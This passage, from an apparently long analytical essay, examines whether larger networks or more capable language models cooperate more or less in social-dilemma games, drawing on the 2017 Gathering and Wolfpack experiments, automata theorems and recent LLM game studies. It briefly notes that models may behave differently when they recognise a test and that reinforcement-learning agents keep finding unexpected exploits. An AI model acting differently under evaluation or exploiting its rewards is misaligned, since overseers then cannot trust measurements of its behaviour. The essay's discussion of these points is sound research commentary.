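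They use financial markets to argue against the hope that better prediction will solve the problem. Traders act on forecasts, which changes the prices being forecast, and decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range predictions. They add that even a system that predicted everyone's reactions would lack the legitimacy that open societies demand of consequential decisions. They also argue that competition selects for cooperation when partners meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and can punish defection, but that AI deployment often fails to meet these conditions because operators can retrain systems or hide them behind intermediaries.

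Their one empirical claim about scale, in an appendix, is that reinforcement-learning agents keep finding unexpected exploits "as they scale". They cite Baker and colleagues' 2020 study of tool use, but don't specify whether scale means larger networks, more training or both. They don't cite the 2017 study, even though Leibo worked on both papers. Other safety researchers have been interested in the 2017 games as settings for testing ways to secure cooperation, which doesn't depend on the size comparison either. The idea that the comparison forecasts how advanced AI will behave seems to have been far more common in the news than in safety research.

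### What simple games can support

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli gives four reasons why cooperation in experiments like the prisoner's dilemma should not make anyone confident about deployed systems. She writes mainly about language models, and only some of her reasons apply to the players in the 2017 experiments.

She argues that the games are too simple, and that making them more complex makes it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. This objection applies fully to Gathering and Wolfpack. Her second objection is that language models react strongly to how a problem is worded and have probably met the classic games in their training data. This doesn't affect networks that started with no knowledge and saw only coloured squares.

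Tilli's third reason is that current language-model agents are not very strategic, so they may appear cooperative only because they are bad at pursuing their goals. She warns that this could lead to false reassurance. The smaller network in Gathering may be an example. If DeepMind's explanation is right, it was more peaceful because it had trouble learning to aim. The fourth reason is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. This does not apply to the 2017 players, which had no world outside the game to compare it with.

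Tilli proposes studying properties of agents separately, to learn how each one affects the outcome of interactions and to what degree a given agent has it. Her list includes altruism, trustworthiness, the ability to model others and the discount factor, which Leibo and colleagues varied in 2017. It doesn't include network size, which makes sense because a larger network could have more or less of almost any property on the list, depending on its training.

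Tilli suggests that researchers can still use simple games to test hypotheses. If they think that a certain property leads to cooperation, they can build agents with that property and see whether the agents cooperate. Leibo and colleagues defended simplicity on other grounds. They wrote that a more realistic model is preferable to a simpler one only if the added detail changes the conclusions. By that standard, the network-size result justifies using Gathering and Wolfpack instead of a plain payoff table.

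Another defence is that more advanced systems may still use some of today's learning methods, which would make experiments on those methods directly relevant. Even if they do not, the experiments can help develop concepts and tools for later work. The direct relevance is weaker for players as simple as those of 2017.

None of these defences depends on the third premise. A size comparison can test an explanation without predicting anything about large systems. For instance, if the smaller network fires less because aiming is hard, widening the beam to make aiming easier should narrow the gap between the two networks.

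## Why a larger network can favour either cooperation or defection

Leibo and colleagues explained their opposite trends by which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering it is attacking, and in Wolfpack it is hunting together. A simple threshold model turns this explanation into testable predictions. Game theorists have proved similar results for players much simpler than neural networks.

### A threshold model

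The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose that a network needs some minimum number of hidden units to learn each of two behaviours. A player whose network can learn only one of them adopts that one, and a player whose network can learn both adopts whichever earns it more.

In Gathering, let peaceful apple-picking take 5 units and tagging a moving rival take 25. In Wolfpack, let hunting alone take 5 units and hunting jointly take 25. The model then predicts these behaviours at three network sizes:

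| Game and incentive | 10 units | 40 units | 160 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, scarce apples | Peaceful | Aggressive | Aggressive |
| Gathering, plentiful apples | Peaceful | Peaceful | Peaceful |
| Wolfpack, large group bonus | Hunts alone | Hunts jointly | Hunts jointly |
| Wolfpack, small group bonus | Hunts alone | Hunts alone | Hunts alone |

Extra units make the harder behaviour available to a player, and the model predicts no further trend with size after that. Whether the player uses it depends on the rewards, which is why players with plentiful apples stay peaceful at every size. With scarce apples and a large bonus, comparing 10 units with 40 would reproduce the 2017 pattern, in which the larger network defects more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Under the same conditions, a comparison of 40 units with 160 would show no effect of size in either game.

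Networks with fewer than 5 units would learn neither cooperation nor defection, but the behaviour metric would count their random firing as defection. A Gathering player that chose among its eight actions at random would fire on one step in eight, probably more often than a trained peaceful player. Measured defection would fall as networks grew past 5 units and rise again past 25.

Real networks are unlikely to have such sharp thresholds, because luck early in training affects which behaviours a player discovers. Suppose that players learn to aim in 10% of training runs with 10 units, 60% with 40 units and 95% with 160 units, and that those who learn to aim fire on 10% of steps while the others fire on 2%. The average firing rates are then 2.8%, 6.8% and 9.6%. The average rises with size because more players learn to aim, but each player still fires at one of the same two rates. A graph of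 averages can't distinguish this from a gradual rise in every player's aggression, but a graph with one point per training run would show two clusters.

In the model, each behaviour also has a fixed threshold, but the threshold probably depends on the partner too. Leibo and colleagues point out that it may be hard to learn to cooperate with a partner that consistently defects, and that players often learn what to do and how to do it at the same time. A wolf whose partner always rushes at the prey will seldom experience a joint capture, so it may never learn to hunt jointly, however large its network is. Two large networks could therefore start from the same point and end up with different behaviours, depending on what each learned first. Size could still matter above both thresholds if it changed which skill was learned first, but the model gives no reason to expect this to favour cooperation.

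A behaviour can also have several versions. The wolves in the 2017 paper had two ways of hunting jointly, and one may take a smaller network than the other. Outside these two games, Leibo and colleagues give the example of a narrow corridor, where standing aside for a partner and blocking a rival both take coordination. Predicting the direction of a size effect therefore requires knowing which behaviour is harder in that game.

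### Testing the explanation

A wider beam makes aiming easier, but the most direct test in Gathering would remove the need to aim altogether. If the beam automatically hit the rival whenever the rival was in view, both network sizes should learn to attack, and the difference between them should disappear.

Networks of both sizes might well become more aggressive, since attacks would succeed more often, so the test is about the difference in aggression between them, not the overall level. The number of times each player tags its rival would be a better measure than the firing rate, because a player that never misses needs only two shots per removal.

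If the larger network still attacked more when aiming was automatic, difficulty in aiming could not be the whole explanation. The larger network might also be better at learning that an attack now leads to more apples later, an advantage that automatic aiming would not remove.

The counterpart in Wolfpack is a scripted partner that always goes to the prey and waits there. The learning wolf would then hunt jointly just by approaching the prey, so a small network should do this as well as a large one.

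A more demanding test would try to reverse the trend within a single game. Researchers could change Gathering so that aiming is automatic and apples ripen only while the two players stand on opposite sides of the patch. Peaceful collection would then be the harder behaviour, so a larger network should defect less. A reversal they had predicted would be much stronger evidence than an explanation devised after seeing the results.

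Researchers could test whether networks below the threshold are unable to represent aggression or only fail to learn it by trial and error. They could train a small network to copy the recorded moves of a large, aggressive one. If the copy attacks just as well, the small network has enough units to represent the behaviour, and longer training or better exploration might produce the same aggression without extra units.

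### A game with a known last round

Mathematicians can work out exactly which strategies a finite automaton, one of the simplest models of a computer, can play at a given size. An automaton's size is its number of internal states. It starts in one of these states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's reply determines the next state.

A machine that always defects needs one state. Tit for tat needs two, one for each move it may have to copy. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever, also needs two. A machine that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then cooperates again needs four, because it has to track how many rounds of punishment are left.

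Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 for exactly 100 rounds, and both know the length. In round 100, each does better to defect because there are no later rounds for its choice to affect. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in round 99 can't win cooperation in round 100, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If strategies are unrestricted, both players defect in every round of any equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In experiments, however, people often cooperate to some extent, as Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*.

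The game theorist Abraham Neyman offered a solution in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players are entirely selfish and fully informed, but their strategies can have only limited complexity.

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player that cooperates in all 100 rounds earns 100 × 3 = 300 points. The best play is to defect only in the last round, which earns 99 × 3 + 4 = 301 points, but the player must know when round 100 has come.

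A machine needs 100 states to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect. While both players cooperate, it receives the same input in every round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the moves that followed and never defect. It therefore needs a different state for each of the 99 cooperative rounds and one more for the defection.

A machine with 99 states must defect by round 99 if it defects at all. If it first defects in round t, it earns 3 in each earlier round, 4 in round t, and at most 1 in each round after that:

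3(t − 1) + 4 + (100 − t) = 2t + 101

At t = 99 this gives 299, one point less than full cooperation, and earlier defections score even less. Two grim-trigger players with at most 99 states each therefore have no reason to change strategy, and neither do two tit-for-tat players. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* give the general rule that, in a game of n rounds, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if every machine must have at least 2 and fewer than n states.

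In this one game, more capacity can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on the starting point:

| States allowed to each player | What the limit permits | Consequence for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same move in every round | Only constant defection is an equilibrium |
| 2 to 99 | Retaliation, but no betrayal timed for round 100 | Two grim-trigger players can cooperate throughout |
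| 100 | Retaliation and a timed betrayal | Grim trigger is no longer a best reply to itself |
| 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 or more | Every possible strategy | Only constant defection remains |

The second state lets a player respond to a defection, which makes cooperation possible. The hundredth lets it exploit a cooperative partner without facing retaliation. A researcher comparing one state with two would conclude that capacity promotes cooperation, while one comparing 99 with 100 would conclude the opposite.

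The number in the last row comes from giving the machine a separate state for every sequence of moves its partner could have made so far. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 such sequences, about 10³⁰. The number of possible strategies is so much larger that, according to Neyman, writing it out would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

### Keeping larger machines busy

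Neyman's theorem also covers machines with far more states than the game has rounds. This matters because a modern computer can easily count to 100, so a limit of 99 states on a 100-round game may look contrived. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' state limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for full cooperation. If a million rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply with k = 3, the limits can be anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁸ states.

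These larger machines have more than enough states to count the rounds, so the players must occupy each other's states with something else. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes the method as a "password to heaven". The players begin with a sequence of moves that uses up their states, so they cannot identify the point near the end where defecting would benefit them.

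The Illinois slides set out one version of the method:

1. In the first d rounds, each player plays a string of moves as its "business card".
2. In the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in score that the cards caused.
3. They then cooperate for a long stretch. At the end of it, each proves that it remembers both cards by playing a combination of the two, and they repeat this step until the game ends.
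4. If either player departs from the plan, the other defects from then on.

To combine the cards, a player compares them position by position and plays one move where they agree and the other where they differ.

The cards work because they are random. A card of 20 moves can take 2²⁰ forms, about a million, and a machine that must recall an arbitrary card later needs at least one state for each. Exchanging cards of this length takes up only a small part of a 10,000-round game. Each extra move doubles the number of states needed, so a slightly longer card can fill a much larger machine.

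The method fails only when the machines are exponentially large. To occupy 2ᵀ states, a card would have to last as long as the game, leaving no rounds for cooperating. The theorems give roughly the same threshold. Neyman's *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (1998) extended the result to two-player games in general, for limits on machine size that grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. His survey adds that once every player's limit exceeds a certain exponential function of the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as for players with no limits, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection.

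These theorems show only that cooperation is possible. Two players that always defect are in equilibrium at every size in the table, and full cooperation is only one of a wide range of payoffs that the 1998 result allows. Neyman also assumes that each player already has its best strategy within the limit. A learning agent has to find that strategy, so it could fail to cooperate even where a cooperative equilibrium exists.

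### When players prefer smaller machines

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) obtained nearly the opposite result with the same kind of machine. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) trace one line of research to Neyman, who limits how much computation a player can do, and another to Rubinstein, who lets a player use any finite machine but penalises computation.

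Rubinstein's players repeat the game forever and care first about their average payoff. Between two machines with the same average payoff, they prefer the one with fewer states. His payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and -1 rather than 4, 3, 1 and 0, but subtracting one point from each doesn't change the incentives.

Even this slight preference for simplicity undermines grim trigger. Two grim-trigger players cooperate forever, so neither enters its punishment state. Each can delete that state to become simpler and still earn 3 per round. But a machine without a punishment state cooperates unconditionally, so its partner can earn 4 per round by always defecting. Tit for tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compares the loss of the unused state to the decay of institutions and human abilities that nobody uses.

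Players can get around the problem by using the punishment state at the start. Rubinstein's 2021 survey describes a two-state machine that begins in a state called Showoff, where it defects. It switches to cooperation only after its partner has also defected, and returns to Showoff if the partner defects later. Two such machines defect once and then cooperate forever, for an average of 3. A player that used only one state and always defected would earn 1 and 4 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. One that always cooperated would earn 0, because its partner would never leave Showoff. Neither player gains by dropping a state, so the pair is in equilibrium.

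Rubinstein's 1986 paper rules this out with a stricter requirement called semi-perfect equilibrium, under which a player's machine must be the best choice at every stage of the game, not only at the start. After the first round, the players no longer need the Showoff state, so each would drop it and cooperation would again have no protection. Under this requirement, the players can only defect constantly or take turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs used here, equal turns earn each of them an average of 2, less than the 3 they would get from cooperating. The threat of punishment survives when they take turns because a player uses the same state to exploit its partner and to punish a partner that refuses to be exploited in turn.

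Costs don't have to be tiny for the weaker kind of equilibrium to survive. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, subtract a cost λ for every state from the average payoff. The Showoff machine then earns 3 − 2λ and constant defection against it earns 2.5 − λ, so cooperation is worth keeping as long as λ is at most 0.5. Longer opening displays don't raise this limit. For an opening of N defections, the general formula is

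λ ≤ [N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)]

With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is (2N − 1)/(N² + N), which equals 0.5 for N = 1 and N = 2 and falls as N increases further. Muhammad and Joseph proved that no other design does better. Under Rubinstein's stricter requirement, any positive cost rules out lasting mutual cooperation.

The set of possible outcomes also depends on whether players may choose their machines at random. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014), they may, and each state in a machine carries a small penalty. Some states serve two purposes, and a partner that discovered which ones could exploit them. But discovering this takes a larger machine, and the penalty for the extra states exceeds the gain. As the penalty per state approaches zero, the players can achieve essentially every payoff that gives each of them more than constant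 defection would. Hernández and Solan test their machines only at the start of the game, so they do not overturn the 1986 result.

### Evolution with a charge for size

The results so far concern players that choose the best available machine. Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, instead evolved a population of automata with a genetic algorithm, a search method that copies the more successful strategies more often, then randomly alters and recombines the copies. The automata played a prisoner's dilemma of limited length and defected often at first.

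When Ho put no penalty on complexity, the population came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when he penalised machines for their size, but developed as before when he instead penalised them for switching between states.

Rubinstein's argument suggests why the two penalties differ. In a cooperative population, a machine that can retaliate gets the same payoff as one that always cooperates, but it has more states. A penalty on size therefore favours unconditional cooperators, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them. A penalty on switching states doesn't favour unconditional cooperators over tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat players cooperating with each other never leave their cooperative state and so incur no penalty.

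The effect of a size penalty also depends on how large the penalty is. Van Veelen and García, in *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), studied evolution in repeated games with small complexity costs. None of the more cooperative equilibria was safe from indirect invasion, in which a harmless new strategy spreads and makes it possible for a harmful one to invade. The average level of cooperation still ranged from zero to the level without any costs, depending on how small the costs were and how large the population was. A size penalty can therefore destroy cooperation, as it did in Ho's simulations, but it does not always do so.

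### Why the results differ

Neyman's and Rubinstein's assumptions differ in how they affect players' ability to retaliate, which protects cooperation, and their ability to count rounds, which threatens it. Neyman limits how many states a player can have but doesn't penalise states within that limit, so a player can keep a punishment state it never uses. In the 100-round example, the limit excludes only the machine that can time a betrayal. Rubinstein sets no limit, but his players drop any state they don't use. Because their game has no last round, counting gives them no advantage, and the state they drop is the one that deterred defection.

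Penalizing complexity can support cooperation. Halpern and Pass explain cooperation in games of known length by penalizing players for using memory. A player must count rounds to defect in the last one. In the 100-round example, that defection gains one point, so a penalty of more than one point for the counter outweighs the gain. The penalty helps cooperation if it applies to counting rounds but stays small for retaliation.

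None of these theorems predicts the outcome of the 2017 experiments. The players in Gathering and Wolfpack had no memory at either network size, so a wider network was not equivalent to an automaton with more states. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a network with no information about earlier rounds can do no more than a one-state machine, whether it has 10 hidden units or 10,000. The 2017 players were also not penalized for the number of hidden units they had, so they had no reason to discard an unused skill to save capacity.

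Extra capacity still affects cooperation through the particular strategies it adds. Networks with memory would allow a closer comparison. If such networks learned to play the 100-round game against a fixed grim-trigger partner, the smallest should cooperate to the end, because always cooperating earns 300 points and always defecting only 103. Under the threshold argument, only networks with enough memory to count the rounds would defect in round 100. But even a large network might never learn to do this, because it would gain only one point.

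## Other games in which the trend changes sign

In other games too, more of something that resembles capacity has raised cooperation under some conditions and lowered it under others. Depending on the study, this was the number of nodes in a network, the number of past rounds a language model could see, the number of neighbours a learner could observe, or the tier of a commercial model. Only the number of nodes is capacity in the strict sense, and in that study the number evolved rather than being set by the researchers.

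### Networks that evolved their own size

*Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) asks whether the demands of cooperating could have driven the evolution of intelligence in animals. It simulates populations of small neural networks and uses the number of nodes as a stand-in for intelligence.

Each network took its own and its partner's payoffs from the previous round as input and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could have up to 10 "cognitive" nodes between input and output, which combined the inputs, and up to 10 "context" nodes. Each context node stored the last value of its cognitive node and fed it back a round later, so traces of earlier rounds could persist. A network with neither kind of node repeated its first move in every round.

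All 50 networks in a population played each other repeatedly. A network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a charge for its nodes, and fitter networks left more offspring. Mutations changed the connection weights and added or removed nodes. The researchers ran this process for 50,000 generations, 10 times for each of two games:

| Repeated game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
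|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | −1 |

The snowdrift game has the same payoff order as chicken, so some cooperation persists even among players that never respond to each other. In these simulations, the level of cooperation among such players was 23%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less, with a rank correlation of −0.2333. In the snowdrift game they cooperated very slightly more, with a correlation of 0.0089. Network size and cooperation share about 5% of their variation in rank (the squared correlation) in the first game and less than 0.01% in the second.

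McNally and colleagues report that both correlations are statistically significant, but this means little for the second. If each generation counts as one observation, each game supplies 500,000, enough to make almost any correlation significant. But consecutive generations are parents and offspring, so they are far from independent. If only one generation in a hundred supplied independent information, a correlation of 0.0089 would be indistinguishable from zero. The change of sign is therefore between a modest negative trend and a practically flat one.

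A clearer result is that, in both games, cooperation fluctuated more when networks were larger. Larger networks could respond to their partners, for example with versions of tit for tat, and these strategies helped cooperation spread. Once cooperation was common, networks that always cooperated also did well and multiplied. Defectors could then exploit them, as could "false cooperators" that cooperated at first and defected later, and cooperation fell again.

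These cycles are also why the correlations can't replace an ablation. Network size and cooperation affected each other. Selection for more nodes was strongest when cooperation was climbing above its one-round level. When cooperation is already common, a network that always cooperates needs no hidden nodes and avoids the penalty for them, so networks may shrink *because* cooperation is high. That alone could produce a negative correlation, even if adding nodes didn't reduce cooperation.

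An ablation would fix every network at, say, 2, 6 or 12 nodes, let only the weights evolve, and compare the populations. It would also need to account for noise. The output function makes it easier for a network to repeat the same move than to switch reliably between cooperating and defecting, so responsive networks make more mistakes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one mistake can set off a round of retaliation. These errors could explain some of the lower cooperation among larger networks.

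The snowdrift payoffs raise a separate problem with the behaviour metric. McNally and colleagues write that mutual cooperation gives the highest joint payoff in both games, but in this one it only ties with one player exploiting the other. Two cooperators earn 5 + 5 = 10, and a defector and a cooperator earn 8 + 2 = 10. Two players who take turns exploiting each other therefore do as well as two who always cooperate, but their measured cooperation is only 50%. The game also narrowly fails the third condition that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma.

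### Memory without extra parameters

Counting cognitive and context nodes together mixes computing power with memory. With language models, a researcher can separate the two more cleanly by showing the same model a longer or shorter record of the game without changing its parameters.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, did this with seven open models and nine record lengths, from no past rounds to the last 80. Two or three copies of a model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round after each one and told the players to maximise their long-run total. The players wrote out their reasoning before each move. Three of the games were:

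- A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0.
- A public goods game, in which each of three players keeps 1 point or pays it into a pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributed point returns only half a point to the player that gave it.
- A trust game, in which mutual cooperation pays 10 each, mutual defection pays 4 each, and a player can earn up to 20 by defecting against a cooperator.

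The fourth game was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount and the one who names less gets a bonus at the other's expense.

Cooperation rates for some of the models show how much the effect of memory varied:

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
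| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

In all six rows, cooperation was much higher with two remembered rounds than with none. Players that can't see past rounds can't reward or punish each other for them, so defecting brings no later penalty. Beyond two rounds, the effect of memory differs between rows. For GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game, comparing 0 rounds with 2 suggests that memory greatly helps cooperation, while comparing 2 with 80 suggests that memory destroys it. Adding states to the automata in the 100-round game similarly had opposite effects over different ranges.

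Liu and colleagues class 18 of their 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", meaning that cooperation declined with longer memory, and 10 as "immune", meaning that cooperation stayed at or above 95%. The division is rough. The immune label doesn't cover players with no memory, and it includes Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, where cooperation fell to 90%. The table does show large collapses, but the 18 cursed combinations also include declines of a few points, such as Mistral-7B's in the trust game, from 38% with two rounds of memory to 35% with 80.

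Five of the seven models were immune in the prisoner's dilemma, but only one was in the trust game. The researchers conclude that immunity depends on how well a model's reasoning fits the particular game, not on its parameter count. Payoffs may also contribute to the difference between the games. The payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 1.5 times that of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and can be twice as much in the trust game. But the prisoner's dilemma is also the game most likely to have appeared in the models' training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the payoffs.

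A longer record could harm cooperation because of its length or its contents. To find out which, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. The models were therefore reacting to the defections on record, which stay in view for longer when the record is longer. A model that sees only two rounds returns to cooperating because the defection has dropped out of its prompt. When a copy of Llama-4-Scout-17B that saw two rounds played one that saw 80, the first cooperated 32% of the time and the second 4%.

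Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time in the trust game when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it answered directly. Answering directly did not help every model, since GPT-OSS-120B cooperated only 2% of the time in that game without written reasoning. When Gemma-3-12B answered directly in the public goods game, it never contributed with two or five rounds in view, but contributed 79% of the time with three. Several other models' direct-answer results also jump at exactly three rounds, to values close to those they had with written reasoning. A mix-up in the settings for those runs seems more likely than a real effect of showing three rounds.

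The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about future consequences, all from the public goods game. With a memory of 80 rounds, its cooperation in the trust game then rose from 35% to 100%. They had selected the examples for their style of reasoning and not for the final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model could have learned to look ahead or just to cooperate. Either way, a little extra training changed its behaviour far more than memory length had, with almost no change in its size.

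### More neighbours to watch

More information usually means a longer history in a repeated two-player game, but in a larger population it can also mean seeing more players at once. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) placed 2,500 learners on a square grid and had each play a prisoner's dilemma with 1 to 12 neighbours. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, so greed and fear were both 0.1.

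Each player learned by Q-learning, the same basic method as in the 2017 experiments, but with a table instead of a neural network. A player observed only how many of its neighbours had just cooperated. With k neighbours there are k + 1 possible counts and two actions for each, so the table has 2(k + 1) entries, which is 8 for 3 neighbours and 26 for 12.

After two million rounds, cooperation was highest among players with 3 neighbours and lower among those with fewer or more. Players with one neighbour almost always defected and cooperated only through random exploration. Even players with 3 neighbours defected most of the time, cooperating for about 6 rounds at a time and then defecting for about 15. Players with 12 neighbours typically cooperated for one round before defecting again, and they switched between the two far more often than random exploration would explain.

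Ku and colleagues attribute the peak to a trade-off between giving a player enough information to notice when cooperation is returned and keeping its table small enough to learn quickly. With 12 neighbours, a player hardly ever sees nine or ten cooperate at once, so its Q-values for those situations remain poor. In the terms used for the 2017 games, some of the decline is a competence failure. The decline might be smaller with a neural network, which could generalise from eight cooperating neighbours to nine.

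Players with more neighbours also had more partners, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. On the grid, each player with fewer than four neighbours picked them at random from the four nearest players. If those choices were one-sided, as the description suggests, a player with one neighbour would have been picked in return only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the player's cooperation could not influence the neighbour it was watching, so there would be no cooperation to return. This could explain much of the low cooperation among players with one neighbour.

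This can't be the whole explanation, because a similar peak appeared at 4 neighbours in a network where links run both ways and some players have many more links than others. A cleaner test of the effect of information would give every player 12 partners and vary how many of them the player can see.

The best-connected players in that network hardly ever cooperated. In earlier models, where players copy their successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards, the best-connected players are usually the most cooperative. Changing the learning rule therefore reversed the relationship between connections and cooperation. A higher learning rate reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods, where players had plenty of experience to learn from, but increased it in large ones, where experience of each situation was scarce.

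### Sharing a limited resource

Some collective problems require the players to do different things. If four devices need power and the supply can serve two, the best outcome is for two to ask and two to wait. Economists call this an El Farol problem, after a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't too crowded.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had groups of three or four language models play a game for 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, every player requested one unit or stayed out. A request earned 1 point if the total number of requests was within a limit, and staying out earned 1 point if the total exceeded it. Otherwise, the player lost a point. The players couldn't communicate, but they saw the number of requests in the last five to ten rounds.

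With four players and a limit of two, groups of larger models exceeded the limit in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Four players deciding by coin toss would exceed it in 31.25%. The paper concludes that more capable models can make collective failures more likely, but warns that the comparison is not fully controlled.

"Larger" here refers to a model's position in its developer's product range. The smaller group contained Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger one Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these pairs come from different generations, so they differ in training as well as size. The 43 runs also differed in the number of players, the limit, the amount of randomness and the personalities assigned by the prompts. The personalities mattered more than the type of model. In three-player groups of larger models with a limit of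 one, cautious players overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models all make requests at the same moment because they reason alike, but the gap between the two groups could come from one group making requests slightly more often, with no synchronised behaviour. If four players choose independently and each makes a request in 64% of rounds, they exceed a limit of two in about 54% of rounds. If each does so in 74% of rounds, they exceed it in about 72%.

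Coin-tossing is also a demanding standard for players told to maximise their own points. If all four players request 65% of the time, none can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium, and it overloads the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this outcome, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

Two figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. The paper sorts players into three types and places 19 of the 20 players from its four-player runs with larger models in the same type. On average, players of that type contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds. Because the limit is two, an overload takes requests from at least three of the four players. Overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, so the average player must have contributed to one in at least 54% of rounds. If these are the same runs, the 19 players alone would raise their type's average above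 21%, even if its other members never contributed to an overload.

### The ratio of supply to players

Whether more sophisticated players cause more overloads depends heavily on how scarce the resource is. Such games can vary separately in whether the players run different models, whether each learns from its own rewards, whether they settle into groups, and how many of them the supply can serve. A simple calculation shows how changing the number the supply can serve can reverse the effect of the other three factors.

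Suppose that seven players learn from the same recent history. Some learn to make a request after a quiet round and the others learn to do so after a busy one. The population has then split into two groups that always do opposite things, a pattern that researchers have long studied in games of this kind. If the groups have three and four members and take turns, they overload the system in these shares of rounds:

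| Limit | Limit ÷ players | Seven coin-tossers | Opposing groups of 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 77% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 23% | 0% |

With a limit of two, even the smaller group is too big, so the learners overload the system every round and the coin-tossers do better. With a limit of four, both groups fit and the learners never overload the system, although the players behave identically in both cases. The crossover comes when the limit is just high enough to fit the larger group. For evenly split groups, this happens when the supply can serve about half the players. An operator could calculate the ratio of supply to players before deploying the system.

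The exact crossover depends on how the players divide. Groups of two and five would overload the system in half of all rounds at any limit from two to four. That is better than coin-tossing at a limit of two and worse at a limit of four, the opposite of the pattern for the even split. The groups of two and five would stop overloading the system only at a limit of five.

In Mori and Johnson's comparison, the supply could serve two of the four players. If the models had split into two pairs that always made opposite choices, they would never have overloaded the supply, so the overloads show that they did not split this way. Mori and Johnson tested the two model sizes only at this ratio of supply to players, so their result can't show whether the larger models would also have done worse with more supply.

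### Payoffs, patience and what counts as capacity

How much players value future rewards can also change the outcome. When Ku and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7, cooperation almost vanished at every neighbourhood size. A researcher who tested only 0.7 would have found no peak and might have concluded that information makes no difference.

Patience had the opposite effect in the 2017 games, where it increased defection. The two findings are compatible, at least in Gathering, because a longer horizon favours whichever behaviour lowers reward at first and raises it later. That behaviour can be cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while in Gathering it is attacking.

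A player's size, memory, information and general sophistication are separate properties, but a commercial model from a higher tier may differ from a cheaper one in all of them. If the higher-tier model cooperates less, we can't tell from that comparison alone which difference was responsible, or whether the result would hold with another payoff table, a larger supply or a longer horizon.

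## What else changes when network size changes

Researchers who train networks from scratch can change the size and keep every other setting the same, which is impossible with commercial language models. But identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison. A learning rate that suits a small network may work badly for a large one, a larger network may learn faster, and its partner may be larger too. Any of these differences can change how often a player cooperates, and researchers can easily mistake that change for an effect of capacity.

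Seven confounds of this kind matter for small multi-agent games. Researchers have demonstrated some of them in such games and others only in agents that learn alone. No published experiment appears to have measured how much any of them contributed to the 2017 results.

### Settings that suit only one size

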